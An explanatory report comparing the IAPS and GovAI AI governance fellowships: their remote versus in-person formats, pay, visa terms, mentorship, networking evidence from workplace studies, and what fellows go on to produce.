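# Remote and in-person AI governance fellowships: the IAPS and GovAI programmes compared

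## What are the two fellowships, and how much of each takes place in person?

AI governance is the study and practice of the rules, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. The field is young, and many people come to it from other backgrounds, such as the civil service, law, software engineering or a philosophy doctorate. Fellowships help them make the move. A fellow is typically paid for about three months to work on a project, with guidance from an expert supervisor and introductions to people already in the field. Fellowships are meant to lead to a longer-term job in a government department, a think tank or an AI company.

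The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) each run a three-month AI governance fellowship. The two organisations began with nearly opposite ideas about where fellows should spend that time.

IAPS is a nonpartisan think tank that researches policy for advanced AI, much of it related to national security. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* lists chip export controls, verification technology and AI-enabled cyberattacks among the fields its fellows work on. IAPS calls itself remote-first, and its staff work from several countries and time zones, so a fellowship that people could do from home suited it.

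GovAI grew out of a research group at Yale and was then based at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It left the university in 2021 and became a non-profit, according to its review of that year. It produces research for governments and AI companies and also trains people. By the end of 2025, it had 40 full-time staff, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It calls its three-month programmes Seasonal Fellowships. These are the UK Summer and Winter Fellowships and a newer edition in Washington.

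### The IAPS fellowship since 2024

IAPS advertised its first round, for the summer of 2024, as a remote programme for ten people with a two-week in-person component. It ran for fourteen weeks, from 8 July to 11 October. The first two weeks, 8 to 19 July, took place in Washington DC, where fellows were to meet the staff and partner organisations and settle on their projects. After that they could work from most countries. IAPS called the Washington trip an essential requirement and allowed exceptions only for certain exceptional candidates. It also asked applicants to be comfortable with remote work and with colleagues who are not online at the same hours. IAPS later reported that twelve people took part, two more than planned.

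This is a remote-with-convenings format: fellows work from where they live and meet in person for short, planned periods.

The next round is harder to document. Longterm Wiki (2026), a largely machine-made reference site, lists 29 IAPS fellows in Washington between September and November 2025. The site's own automated check rated the record "partial", so it deserves some caution. If the entry is right, fellows could probably already spend the whole term in Washington in 2025. Opportunities for Youth's *Fully Funded AI Policy Fellowship 2025* (2026), a reposted advertisement that despite its title covers the summer 2026 round, explicitly offers a choice between Washington and remote work for a cohort running from June to August.

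IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 people, ten of them senior fellows. They range from a second-year undergraduate to a former senior civilian official of the US Army. The IAPS and GovAI programmes draw at least partly on the same people. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on the 2026 list, had just finished a Winter Fellowship at GovAI, and Jamie Bernardi, one of the twelve fellows in IAPS's original cohort, had also been a GovAI fellow.

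The twelve-week spring 2027 round of the IAPS fellowship runs from 22 February to 14 May, and IAPS expects to select up to 45 fellows. It starts with a compulsory two-week in-person residency in Washington, which ends on 5 March. In exceptional circumstances, IAPS can let a fellow start a few weeks late and miss some or all of the residency.

After 5 March, fellows can stay in Washington and work from the IAPS office, work from the IAPS office in London, or work remotely. The two office choices make up the hub option, which is open only to some fellows because IAPS does not sponsor visas. In Washington, fellows share an office with the rest of the local cohort, and IAPS holds regular events. In London, they get access to the office, but IAPS warns applicants to expect less active programming.

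### GovAI's fellowships since 2021

GovAI's fellowship is older. GovAI's *Annual Report 2020*, written when the group still belonged to Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, mentions a Governance of AI Fellowship with applications due to open in spring 2021, but gives no cohort size or location. After leaving the university, GovAI relaunched with an office in Oxford and a twice-yearly fellowship for junior researchers. Its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* lists 12 fellows for 2022, 24 for 2023 and an expected 37 for 2024. The *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives the final 2024 figure as 36, three times the 2022 total.

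Throughout this period, GovAI described the fellowship as bringing a cohort to Oxford. The cohort is residential, meaning that all fellows live in or near one city and work from one office for the whole term, though they need not share a house. In its call for summer 2023, GovAI said fellows would join the team in Oxford for three months. A year later, GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2024* described a "full-time and in-person role".

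There is no sign of a remote Seasonal Fellowship cohort in GovAI's annual reports or its calls for applicants from 2022 onwards. The format in 2021, during the pandemic, is unclear because GovAI's annual review gives neither a format nor a headcount for that year's fellowship. GovAI has run its Policy Programme remotely. This is a part-time course of guided reading, workshops and seminars that people fit around a job or a degree. GovAI piloted an eight-week version in early 2023 and ran a twelve-week remote version in 2025, which sixteen people completed. The course should not count as evidence of a remote Seasonal Fellowship.

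In April 2025 GovAI moved its UK office from Oxford to King's Cross in central London, partly to be nearer to policymakers. The fellowship remained full-time and in person. The *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* offered twelve weeks in the London office, from 8 June to 28 August. The *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* has the same terms for 18 January to 9 April 2027, and the summer 2027 fellowship will run from 7 June to 27 August. The cohorts have kept growing. GovAI's job advertisement *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* put each London cohort at about 40 to 50 people, more than GovAI hosted in the whole of 2024.

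GovAI later added a fellowship in Washington. GovAI's *DC Fellowship 2025/26* announced the first edition with two possible start dates, 15 September 2025 and January 2026, but GovAI says the cohort began in October 2025. This edition is also in person, with desks in GovAI's Washington office, so GovAI added a second city but no remote option. It planned a larger Washington cohort for summer 2026, and its current opportunities page describes two Washington editions a year of roughly 20 people each. The summer 2027 Washington edition has the same dates as the one in London.

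GovAI's 2025 annual report gives two different totals for the year's fellows. The opening note by the director, Ben Garfinkel, mentions a record 74 participants, while the chapter on talent development gives 81. The second figure is probably more reliable, because the report's percentages fit only that one. GovAI reports growth of 125% for the year, which from a base of 36 gives exactly 81, whereas 74 would be an increase of about 106%. It also describes its plan for around 100 fellows in 2026 as a rise of nearly 25%, which fits 81; from 74, the rise would be 35%. These calculations prove only that the talent chapter uses 81 consistently, but they are still better evidence than a single number in an introduction. It is unclear where the 74 came from, though it may be an earlier count.

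The same report places both UK cohorts of 2025 in the new London office, but GovAI moved there in April, so this can be true of at most the last days of the cohort that began in January. GovAI's call for that cohort, which Ogar (2024) reposted on the listings site Opportunity Desk as *Center for the Governance of AI Winter Fellowship 2025 (£9,000 stipend)*, gave the location as Oxford. GovAI's *Research Management Associate/Research Manager (Fellowship)*, a staff vacancy with a deadline of 9 March 2025, still describes the office as "currently located in Oxford". The winter fellows must therefore have started in Oxford. If their term ended in early or mid-April, as GovAI's winter terms now do, a few of them may have seen the London office before they left.

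The annual report makes a smaller error about the summer cohort, giving its start as July. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025* gave the dates as 9 June to 31 August. None of these discrepancies affects the format, since the fellows were in an office together either way, but the winter 2025 cohort belongs with the Oxford years in any comparison with the London years.

### Research and Applied Tracks

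Both programmes now offer a Research Track and an Applied Track. Research Track fellows produce a substantial piece of research, such as a report or a journal article, while Applied Track fellows do practical work. GovAI first tried the Applied Track in London in summer 2026, because employers in the field were asking for people who do things other than research. Its Washington fellows all still do a research project.

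Both fellowships have an Applied Track, but the two tracks cover different work. The IAPS track is for hands-on policy work, and past fellows have run policy workshops, helped to evaluate grant applications and collaborated on policy memos. GovAI's track leans towards operations, communications, events, fundraising and programme management, often on projects proposed by outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. GovAI directs applicants who want to do policy research, or explain research to policymakers, to its Research Track. Someone who wants to brief legislators might therefore belong on the Applied Track at IAPS but the Research Track at GovAI.

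### The share of time in person

A remote IAPS fellow in spring 2027 spends two of the twelve weeks in person, or about 17% of the fellowship. In 2024 the in-person period was also two weeks, but the programme was longer, so the share was about 14%. Extensions lower the share. Fellows can apply to stay on, and more than half of the last cohort did so, for between four and twelve weeks. A remote fellow who stayed the full twelve extra weeks and never travelled again would have spent about 8% of the fellowship in person with other fellows.

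| Fellow | Weeks in person | Total weeks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS 2024 | 2 (Washington) | 14 | 14% |
| IAPS spring 2027, remote | 2 (Washington) | 12 | 17% |
| IAPS spring 2027, remote, with a twelve-week extension | 2 (Washington) | 24 | 8% |
| IAPS spring 2027, Washington hub | 12 (Washington) | 12 | 100% |
| IAPS spring 2027, London hub | 2 (Washington) and 10 (London) | 12 | 100% |
| GovAI UK, 2026 and 2027 | 12 (London) | 12 | 100% |

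The rows at 100% assume that the fellow comes into the office every week, so they are best read as ceilings.

The two fellowships have very similar calendars. GovAI's fellows spend two weeks exploring the field and choosing a project, then ten weeks carrying it out. IAPS also has two weeks of orientation followed by ten weeks of project work. Both organisations want fellows together in person at the start. Their formats differ during the project work, so any comparison of the formats has to focus on that period.

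The IAPS fellowship was mostly remote in 2024, but that is now true only for fellows who choose to work remotely. Those who stay on in Washington have a format closer to GovAI's than to that of remote fellows in the same IAPS cohort. IAPS's list of its 2026 cohort gives names and biographies but not working locations, so outsiders cannot tell which fellows worked remotely. GovAI's UK fellowship is still in person by default. The only flexibility it advertises is for senior candidates with exceptional profiles, for whom it can sometimes make unspecified accommodations.

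## Why did each organisation choose its format, and who can take part as a result?

IAPS has explained why its fellows can work remotely. GovAI has explained why it moved to London, but it gives no reason in its calls for applicants or annual reports for keeping fellows in the office for the full three months, so its reasons for that have to be inferred.

### Why IAPS lets fellows work remotely

IAPS explained its choice of format most fully in the 2024 call for its first round, where it said that it was excited to build "a diverse, international cohort of fellows" and that it could legally hire in many countries. Recruitment was therefore part of the reason, and convenience probably was too. IAPS had staff in several time zones and already knew how to supervise people remotely, but it would have needed new arrangements to host ten fellows in one place for fourteen weeks. It makes a similar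 point to applicants for spring 2027, telling them that it has the systems and experience to support remote fellows.

IAPS uses the opening weeks in Washington for activities that are harder to do by video call. Fellows meet their supervisor, train on AI systems and policy problems, workshop their projects, and attend roundtables, policy briefings and informal networking events. IAPS's 2025 job advertisement for a *(Senior) Programs Associate* helps to explain the choice of city. The new hire was to bring in policymakers, industry representatives and people from civil society to give fellows "an immersive introduction to AI policy in D.C." IAPS also told candidates that most programme activities would be in the Washington area. Training can happen anywhere, but it is much easier to get senior policymakers to attend events in person if they are held in Washington.

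IAPS's written material does not explain why the stay lasts two weeks, though staff may have done so in its recorded information session on 10 September. The reasons may be practical. IAPS helps to pay for every fellow's travel and accommodation, which would cost far more over three months. Two weeks is also short enough for many people with jobs or families to get away, and fellows from abroad can presumably come on a visitor's visa.

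IAPS originally built its fellowship around remote work, but it now pays fellows $3,000 more if they work from its Washington or London hub. Those in Washington also get a desk, a monitor and daily lunch. IAPS does not say what the extra money is for, but it may be meant to offset the high rents in both cities.

For the summer 2026 round, IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship* promised every fellow, remote or not, a support budget for things like attending conferences or visiting their supervisor, which gave remote fellows some help to meet people in person. The spring 2027 terms include $500 for professional development but do not mention a budget for travel after the opening weeks.

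### Why GovAI moved to London, and why its fellows work there full-time

GovAI announced its move from Oxford to London in its 2024 annual report. It expected London to offer a larger pool of talent, proximity to policymakers and stronger connections to other civil society organisations. It also wanted a bigger office, with room for growing fellowship cohorts, visiting experts, seminars and roundtables. It accepted that the move would disrupt its staff but thought an international hub would be better for its talent programmes and policy work.

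A year later, GovAI said it could act as a central node in the field from its King's Cross office. It had some evidence for this, because in November 2025 the office hosted an event on AI governance since the 2023 Bletchley summit, with talks by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and the prime minister's AI adviser, Jade Leung.

Fellows may have gained less from events like this than the report implies. GovAI gives dates for three events at the new office in 2025: a launch party on 5 June, a seminar on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks on 31 July, and the Bletchley event on 10 November. Only the seminar took place during a UK fellowship term. But GovAI also arranges separate question-and-answer sessions with experts for its fellows, and being in London presumably makes it easier to find speakers.

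All of these are stronger reasons to be in London than to be there five days a week, since a fellow could live in Birmingham and take the train in for the seminars. GovAI also applied the attendance rule in Oxford, before the move.

GovAI comes closest to explaining its choice of format in a staff vacancy from early 2025, where it wrote that the fellowships bring cohorts together at its offices, enable them to do supervised research and connect them to others in the field. This describes what the fellowships do but doesn't explain why they are in person, since IAPS tries to do most of the same things with fellows who are in the same place for only two weeks.

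Each organisation most likely runs its fellowship the way it runs the rest of its work, as its rules for staff closely resemble its rules for fellows. GovAI grew out of a university research group, where people usually work in the same building. It requires the research managers who coach its UK fellows to be based in London during fellowship periods, and allows short spells of remote work only between those periods. When IAPS advertised for programme staff in 2025, it preferred people in Washington but would consider a remote candidate who could travel there regularly.

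GovAI has run its Policy Programme remotely, so it has no general objection to remote teaching, but it seems to intend the fellowship for people who can set aside their other work for three months.

### Pay, visas and exceptions

Under the published terms for early 2027, who can take part depends on more than whether a fellowship is remote or residential and whether applicants live nearby or can easily move. These terms include those for GovAI's newer American edition, which its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* sets out.

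| | IAPS, remote | IAPS, Washington or London hub | GovAI, London | GovAI, Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the term | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows | $21,000, or $27,000 for senior fellows | £12,000 | $21,000 |
| Other support | Travel and accommodation for the opening weeks | Travel and accommodation for the opening weeks | Travel to London, weekday lunches | Travel to Washington, weekday lunches |
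| Work visa | None, but IAPS can hire in many countries | None; the Washington hub requires the right to work in the US | Three-month UK visa | None; applicants need the right to work in the US |
| Part-time places | A few, for exceptional candidates | A few, for exceptional candidates | None advertised; senior candidates can ask for adjustments | Possible for some Washington professionals |

Visa sponsorship depends more on the city than on the format. GovAI sponsors work visas for its residential fellowship in London but not for the one in Washington. IAPS does not sponsor work visas for the UK or the US. It will write an invitation letter to support a fellow's visa application for the opening weeks, but the fellow has to get the visa. The remote option also has legal limits, because IAPS cannot hire in every country. It says the exceptions vary with individual circumstances and invites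 applicants to ask about their own country.

A remote IAPS fellow earns more than a GovAI fellow in London unless the pound is worth at least $1.50. In early 2025 GovAI converted £80,000 to about $100,000, or $1.25 to the pound, and at that rate its current London salary is worth $15,000. A remote fellow can also live somewhere much cheaper than London, while GovAI offers no separate help with housing in its call. In Washington, an ordinary IAPS fellow at the hub and a GovAI fellow both receive $21,000.

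### Three applicants

A parent who lives in Manchester or Nairobi and cannot relocate for three months could not do the London fellowship unless GovAI made an exception for her as a senior candidate. IAPS would let her do ten of the twelve weeks from home, but she would still need childcare for the two weeks in Washington. Neither fellowship call mentions help with childcare, though GovAI's research managers get a childcare budget of £5,000 a year. IAPS allows a late start in exceptional circumstances, which could spare her the trip, but she would then miss most of the in-person time that a remote fellow gets.

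GovAI's residential format is a barrier mainly to people who live outside London. If the same parent lives in London, GovAI may suit her better than IAPS, because she could go home every evening rather than spend a fortnight across the Atlantic.

GovAI accepts applications from anywhere in the world, so a recent graduate in Brazil with no right to work in Britain or the United States could apply. If she won a place in London, GovAI would sponsor her visa and support her travel. She would have to stay in the country where she applied for the visa for some time while it was being processed. The visa would last only three months, so she would probably need a new one to take a job in London afterwards.

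At IAPS she could work from home if IAPS could hire her in Brazil. She could not work from either hub, so she would not receive the $3,000 supplement. She would still need permission to enter the United States for the opening weeks. IAPS does not say what happens if the United States refuses a fellow a visa. It might treat this as an exceptional circumstance and let her miss the Washington stay, but it does not promise to. In that case she would spend the whole fellowship at home, while at GovAI she could spend twelve weeks in an office with her cohort. For someone without a work permit, the residential programme is therefore the more reliable way to meet people in the field.

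For a senior official who wants to keep her job, time is a bigger concern than visas. IAPS offers some part-time places, with proportionally reduced pay, to exceptional candidates who have day jobs or other commitments. She could do most of the work from where she lives, but she would have to spend two weeks in Washington. GovAI's London and Washington fellowships are both full-time by default, though in Washington GovAI may arrange a part-time fellowship for government staffers, think-tank researchers and other local professionals whose work is relevant to AI governance.

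A senior candidate would have to negotiate changes to the London fellowship with GovAI, which asks senior candidates to send a CV and a short explanation of the adjustments they would need. Past London cohorts have included senior government officials, but GovAI does not say whether any of them had special terms. In 2024, GovAI also let some fellows join outside the usual dates in exceptional cases, but the winter 2027 call does not include this option.

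If she works in American policy, GovAI's part-time US AI Policy Program might be more realistic. It takes five hours a week for twelve weeks, with live sessions after normal working hours. However, it is a course and doesn't include the supervised project of a fellowship. Both organisations seem to think a standard three-month fellowship is a poor fit for someone in the middle of a career, and both have looked for other ways to reach senior people. IAPS was considering a non-resident fellowship in 2025. GovAI planned a Senior Visiting Fellowship for the same year, and a more recent vacancy on its opportunities page still lists piloting a senior visitor programme as a possible project for the new hire.

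It is hard for applicants to judge how much to rely on these exceptions, because neither organisation says how many it grants or whether asking for one affects an applicant's chances. Both reserve most of them for "exceptional" people or circumstances, but almost everyone they admit is exceptional by ordinary standards. GovAI receives nearly 20,000 applications a year for around 100 places, and IAPS had nearly 6,000 applicants for 30 places in 2025, an acceptance rate of about 0.5% in each case.

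## What is known about the effects on networking and mentorship?

Fellows at IAPS and GovAI have a similar number of planned one-to-one meetings each week, whether they work from home or in an office. An office mainly adds unplanned contact with other fellows, staff and visitors. Neither organisation has published figures on how much this extra contact helps. The evidence comes from the programmes' own surveys, brief records of individual fellows, and research on remote work in other settings.

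### Contacts during the term

In early 2027, one Research Track fellow might work remotely for IAPS, another from its Washington office, and a third at GovAI in London.

The two IAPS fellows start together and have the same programme in the opening weeks in Washington. In 2025, IAPS advertised for programme staff who could plan events for 10 to 120 people. Cohorts have about 30 fellows, so the larger events would presumably have included many outsiders.

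Remote fellows go home after 5 March. From then on, IAPS schedules most of their contact with other people: weekly meetings with their mentor and an IAPS manager, coaching, and work-in-progress sessions where staff comment on projects. They present their own projects in the final week. IAPS also promises access to its professional network, but fellows have to ask for introductions and arrange the calls themselves.

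Fellows at the Washington hub have the same meetings as remote fellows, but they can also talk to other fellows, IAPS staff and visiting experts without making an appointment. The London hub has fewer events than the Washington one.

After the first two weeks, GovAI's London fellows have more scheduled activities than remote IAPS fellows do. For winter 2027, GovAI promises weekly seminars, Q&A sessions with experts, skills workshops, work-in-progress meetings and social events. Fellows also work alongside a cohort of 40 to 50 people. Other people pass through the office too, as GovAI set up a visitors programme there in 2025 and experimented with offering co-working space.

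| Contact | IAPS, remote | IAPS, Washington | GovAI, London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Weekly | Weekly | Weekly under the summer 2026 terms |
| Manager or coach | Weekly | Weekly | Weekly |
| Work-in-progress sessions | Weekly | Weekly | Yes, frequency not stated |
| Events with outside experts | Mostly in the opening weeks | Opening weeks, then regular office events | Throughout the term |
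| Shared office | None after the opening weeks | Throughout | Throughout |
| Lunch at the office | None after the opening weeks | Daily | Weekdays |

As a rough comparison, someone who comes into the London office every weekday for twelve weeks has nearly 60 lunches with other people in the field. A remote IAPS fellow has about ten, during the ten working days in Washington. Seminars and expert sessions would be fairly easy to move online, but the conversations at those extra lunches are much harder to reproduce by video call.

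IAPS's summer 2026 support budget could make up part of this difference for remote fellows. The 2025 round also had a support budget, according to *applications are now open for the fully funded iaps ai policy fellowship*, Opportunities for Everyone's repost of the IAPS call. The same call offered office space and regular events to fellows who stayed in Washington, so the hub option already existed in 2025.

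Fellows in either format can also make contacts through their projects. In IAPS's first cohort, which was remote after the opening weeks, Amin Oueslati, Jonathan Schmidt and Tereza Zoumpalova all worked with The Future Society, an outside AI policy organisation. According to IAPS, all three then joined The Future Society's staff, in Berlin, Brussels and Paris respectively. They evidently built strong working relationships without sharing an office with the IAPS cohort, though they may have worked in person with The Future Society.

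GovAI's Applied Track can work similarly. GovAI has taken project ideas from the funders Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving and from the Safe AI Forum, which organises international dialogues on AI safety. A fellow who takes on one of these projects has a reason to talk to a possible future employer or funder from the start.

### What fellows have told the programmes

GovAI has asked its fellows about networking more than once. Participants in its surveys up to early 2024 overwhelmingly found the fellowship valuable, and GovAI highlighted the subject knowledge they gained and the useful connections they made within GovAI and the wider field. It gave no percentages or response rates.

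A year later, GovAI reported on its first comprehensive alumni survey. It concluded that it had contributed greatly to alumni's later careers by expanding their professional networks, and it planned more events to connect current fellows with alumni. The survey is better evidence than one taken in the last week of a fellowship, because alumni have had time to find out which contacts were useful. But GovAI's summary omits the number of respondents, and alumni who left the field may have been less likely to reply, which would make the networks look more useful than they were.

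The alumni who answered did the fellowship before GovAI moved to London, most or all of them in Oxford. Their answers support the claim that fellows in a residential cohort make useful contacts, but they don't show whether the move to London has improved networking, or how many of the contacts came from working in the same office for three months. An Oxford fellow might have met the same people at a two-week event or through a supervisor's introductions.

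Overall satisfaction is even less useful for comparing formats, because people who have just had a free place on a very selective programme will probably recommend it in either format. In its 2026 advertisement for a London research manager, GovAI wrote that around 90% of fellows were very likely to recommend the in-person fellowship. In 2025, 90% of respondents from GovAI's remote Policy Program said they would strongly recommend it. Only sixteen people completed that course, so one person's answer could change the result by six percentage points or more. The two programmes also differ in length, workload and purpose.

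IAPS has published less, but it tells applicants that fellows on the Washington track describe building relationships in the office as "one of the most valuable parts of the program". This is the most direct statement from either organisation about the value of sharing an office, and IAPS also has remote fellows. However, IAPS does not say how many people it asked, and the statement appears in its pitch for the Washington track.

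Even a careful survey of those fellows would be subject to a selection effect, a difference in results caused by who took part rather than by the programme. People who move to Washington for three months probably care more about meeting people there than those who stay at home, and they may be better at it. Data on what remote fellows in the same cohort valued most would help, but IAPS has not published any.

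### Fellows who have done both programmes

People who have done both fellowships, such as Jamie Bernardi and Calvin Duff, could say a good deal about how the programmes differ, but neither Bernardi nor Duff appears to have published a comparison.

Bernardi's case is clearer. According to *Jamie Bernardi*, a short IAPS biography, he did GovAI's 2024 Winter Fellowship. GovAI was still in Oxford then. That summer he joined IAPS's first fellowship round, which IAPS had advertised as remote-first, so he experienced both formats within a year.

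At GovAI he co-wrote a paper on how society can adapt to advanced AI. His four co-authors included Markus Anderljung, now GovAI's director of policy and research. For IAPS he planned to study what Britain and the United States could learn from each other's AI policies, which would give him a reason to seek out people in both countries. The biography doesn't cover how he met his collaborators or whether he found it harder to meet people after he left Washington.

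Bernardi's comparison of the two programmes would also be unusual. He had already co-founded BlueDot Impact, an education charity that introduces people to AI safety and governance, so he probably knew many people in the field before either fellowship. He also had his GovAI contacts by the time he started at IAPS. A newcomer who did the programmes in the opposite order might have a very different view.

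Duff is harder to use as a comparison because IAPS does not say where he worked. If he chose the Washington or London hub, both of his fellowships were mostly in person.

Other fellows' records show that a remote cohort can at least produce collaborations. In 2024 Christian Chung, a doctoral student at Princeton, and Romeo Dean, a master's student at Harvard, worked together at IAPS on how countries might detect violations of international AI treaties. They may have agreed to work together during the opening weeks in Washington and then continued online, which would be a small example of the format working as IAPS intended.

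### Research on short meetings and remote networks

In *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, Yang, Holtz, Jaffe and colleagues (2022) studied how working relationships changed when Microsoft sent its staff home during the pandemic. They used data on the emails, meetings, calls and messages of 61,182 US employees over the first half of 2020. Some employees had already worked remotely before the pandemic, which helped the researchers separate the effect of remote work from the effects of other changes that spring.

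"The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers" found that company-wide remote work at Microsoft made employees' networks more static and more divided. The share of collaboration time that employees spent with people outside their usual groups fell by about 25%. They also communicated less in real time and more through messages that people could answer later.

This matters to fellows because they need contacts outside their immediate team. A remote fellow will still talk to her mentor every week, but she may never meet a researcher in the office who works on a different problem. But Microsoft's employees mostly had established networks, while many fellows start with few contacts in the field. The study also covered ties within one company, and a fellow's most useful contact may well be in a ministry or another think tank. The result gives some reason to expect fewer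 chance contacts among remote fellows, but the 25% figure should not be applied to them.

An earlier experiment offers some support for the IAPS approach of bringing people together briefly. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady, Ganguli and colleagues (2017) recruited biomedical researchers at Harvard Medical School who were interested in a grant and randomly assigned them to 90-minute sessions to share information about their work. Pairs who had attended the same session were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together than pairs who had not.

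The absolute effect was small, as the chance that any given pair would apply together rose from 0.16% to 0.28%. But each researcher could form a pair with many others, and the sessions lasted only an hour and a half. IAPS fellows have two weeks, so they probably form some working relationships they would not have formed otherwise.

However, the Harvard researchers already worked near one another and could easily meet again, unlike an IAPS fellow who flies home to Nairobi. The experiment also compared meeting with not meeting, so it can't show how much GovAI's twelve weeks together add over the two weeks in IAPS's remote option.

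Programmes can also arrange informal contact online. In *Virtual Watercoolers*, a field experiment at a large global company, Bojinov, Choudhury and Lane (2021) randomly gave some remote summer interns the chance to talk informally with senior managers in group video calls. Those interns received higher weekly performance ratings and were more likely to get a full-time job offer. The effects were stronger when the interns and managers were demographically similar.

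Interns on a short remote programme resemble IAPS fellows more than Microsoft's permanent staff do. The main difference is that the senior managers worked for the company deciding whether to hire the interns. Most fellows will need a job somewhere else, so a chat with IAPS's own directors may be worth less to them than one with an official or the head of another think tank. The experiment had no in-person group, so it cannot show whether video calls are as good as meeting in an office. It does suggest that IAPS could help its remote fellows cheaply by holding regular informal calls with senior people from outside the organisation. IAPS does not advertise anything like this in its 2027 call for applications.

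### Supervision and coaching

Both programmes split mentorship between an expert, who advises on the substance of the project, and a staff member, who keeps the fellow on track.

At IAPS, the mentor is an expert from its staff or network. A fellowship coordinator provides weekly one-to-one coaching on career development, project management and productivity. IAPS separately mentions a weekly meeting with a manager, who may be the coordinator. It usually places fellows within their mentor's existing work, so the mentor has a direct interest in how the project turns out.

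GovAI supervisors are mainly responsible for feedback on a fellow's work, and GovAI promised weekly meetings with them in its call for summer 2026. Its research managers also meet each fellow weekly, help with goals, deadlines and the job search, and keep in touch with the supervisor. A fellow in either programme can therefore expect about two scheduled one-to-one meetings a week, or roughly 24 over the term.

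One difference might be how many fellows each coach supports. In London, a GovAI research manager is responsible for 10 to 15 fellows. GovAI's *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, a 2026 job advertisement for the Washington edition, gives a figure of around ten. GovAI would also like that manager to have an established network in Washington, to introduce fellows to experts and employers.

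IAPS does not publish an equivalent ratio. In 2026 it advertised for a programmes associate to join a director and a programmes manager, and it planned two cohorts a year of about 30 fellows. If those three people shared the coaching equally, each would have about ten fellows. With the 45 fellows that IAPS may take in spring 2027, each would have 15. That is about the same as at GovAI, though IAPS may divide the work differently or hire more people.

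#### Where the supervisor works

GovAI's attendance rule applies to research managers but not to supervisors, who can come from outside GovAI. GovAI's own staff are spread across Britain, the United States and the European Union. A fellow could therefore go into the King's Cross office every day and still speak to their supervisor only by video.

This may be common, because GovAI now has far more fellows than researchers. In summer it hosts 60 to 70 fellows at once across London and Washington. Its research team had 17 people at the end of 2025, and GovAI hoped to expand it by 25% to 50% in 2026, to between 21 and 26 people. Even then, without external supervisors, each researcher would have to supervise two or three fellows every summer. GovAI had already expanded its use of external supervisors significantly in 2024, when its cohorts were much smaller.

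IAPS also relies on mentors from outside the organisation. Of the four mentors it features from its 2026 cohort, two work at IAPS. The others are Mauricio Baker, a researcher at RAND and Oxford, and Caroline Jeanmaire, who leads The Future Society's work in Washington. A fellow supervised by Jeanmaire could presumably meet her in person if based at the Washington hub, but a fellow in London would have to call her despite working in an office.

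IAPS plans for every fellow, including remote ones, to meet their supervisor during the opening weeks in Washington. GovAI does not promise this for fellows with external supervisors, so some remote IAPS fellows may have met their supervisor in person when some of GovAI's London fellows have not.

Some of this work can also happen before a fellowship begins. In *My reflections on doing a research fellowship*, a former participant in the Pivotal Fellowship, a similar programme, describes working out a research direction and discussing possible mentors with a research manager between receiving an offer in December and starting in February. This is one person's experience of a different programme, but the choice of mentor may matter more than whether the fellow and mentor work in the same place.

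#### Does proximity lead to more feedback?

*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) compared software engineers at a large American company whose main campus had two buildings several blocks apart. Some engineers worked in the same building as all their teammates, while others had teammates in the other building. Those who sat with their whole team received 22% more online feedback on their code. This advantage largely disappeared when the offices closed in 2020, which suggests that it came from proximity rather than from differences between the teams.

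Engineers who sat together received more feedback but wrote less code. The drop was larger for senior engineers, who presumably spent some of their time helping junior colleagues. Women gave and received more mentoring when they were near their teammates.

Research fellows resemble junior engineers in that both learn a craft from people who can read their drafts and point out mistakes. But the engineers worked together on shared code for years, while fellows mostly have separate projects and only three months. Fellows also meet weekly with a supervisor, so the basic amount of feedback does not depend on who is nearby. Any extra feedback from working in an office is more likely to come from other fellows and staff, and a supervisor who works elsewhere will give an in-person fellow no more feedback than a remote one.

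Emanuel and colleagues also found that having just one distant teammate reduced the feedback among those who sat together. One possible reason is that the whole team moved its discussions online to include that person. IAPS may face the same problem, since its cohorts mix remote and office-based fellows. If it holds its weekly work-in-progress sessions by video, fellows in the Washington office may benefit less from being together than GovAI's fellows do.

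For an applicant who mainly wants close supervision, the supervisor's location may matter more than the programme's format. A remote IAPS fellow who lives in the same city as her mentor could meet him in person more often than a GovAI fellow in London could meet a supervisor in California.

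## What do fellows produce, and where do they go afterwards?

A supervisor can affect what a fellow works on as well as how much feedback they get. This influence matters more at IAPS, where fellows usually join work their supervisor has already begun, than at GovAI, where most fellows choose their own topic.

### How fellows get their projects

IAPS asks new fellows which projects and mentors they prefer and tries to match them, though the mentor has the final say. Research Track fellows agree on a question with their supervisor in the first weeks, then lead the analysis and writing. IAPS also accepts a limited number of independent proposals in each cohort from fellows who have an especially strong idea and the skills to pursue it largely alone.

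After their two weeks of exploration, Research Track fellows at GovAI settle on a proposal with their supervisor's input. Research managers help them choose what to produce, which could be anything from a journal article to a blog post. Applied Track fellows instead work on projects that GovAI or a partner organisation has pitched, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*. Partners in summer 2026 included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation.

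Fellows in the two programmes get their projects differently, which makes it harder to compare what the programmes produce. An IAPS fellow who joins an existing project may start with a clear question and a supervisor who knows the literature, while a GovAI fellow may spend several weeks on an idea that doesn't work. If IAPS fellows published faster, the reason might be how they got their projects rather than remote work.

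Fellows also sometimes change topics. Jamie Bernardi joined IAPS intending to compare British and American AI policy. IAPS later reported that he had worked on cyber defence instead, proposing agreements to give defence agencies early access to AI developers' systems.

### What they produce

IAPS's first cohort produced several kinds of work. Tao Burga, a recent Brown University graduate, co-wrote a paper with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It examined what American chip firms might gain from on-chip mechanisms, which are features built into AI chips to help enforce rules about their use. Christopher Covino, an adviser at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published an article on how the AI industry could regulate itself, using the electricity industry as a model. Tereza Zoumpalova led a public consultation of civil society groups before the 2025 AI summit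 in Paris.

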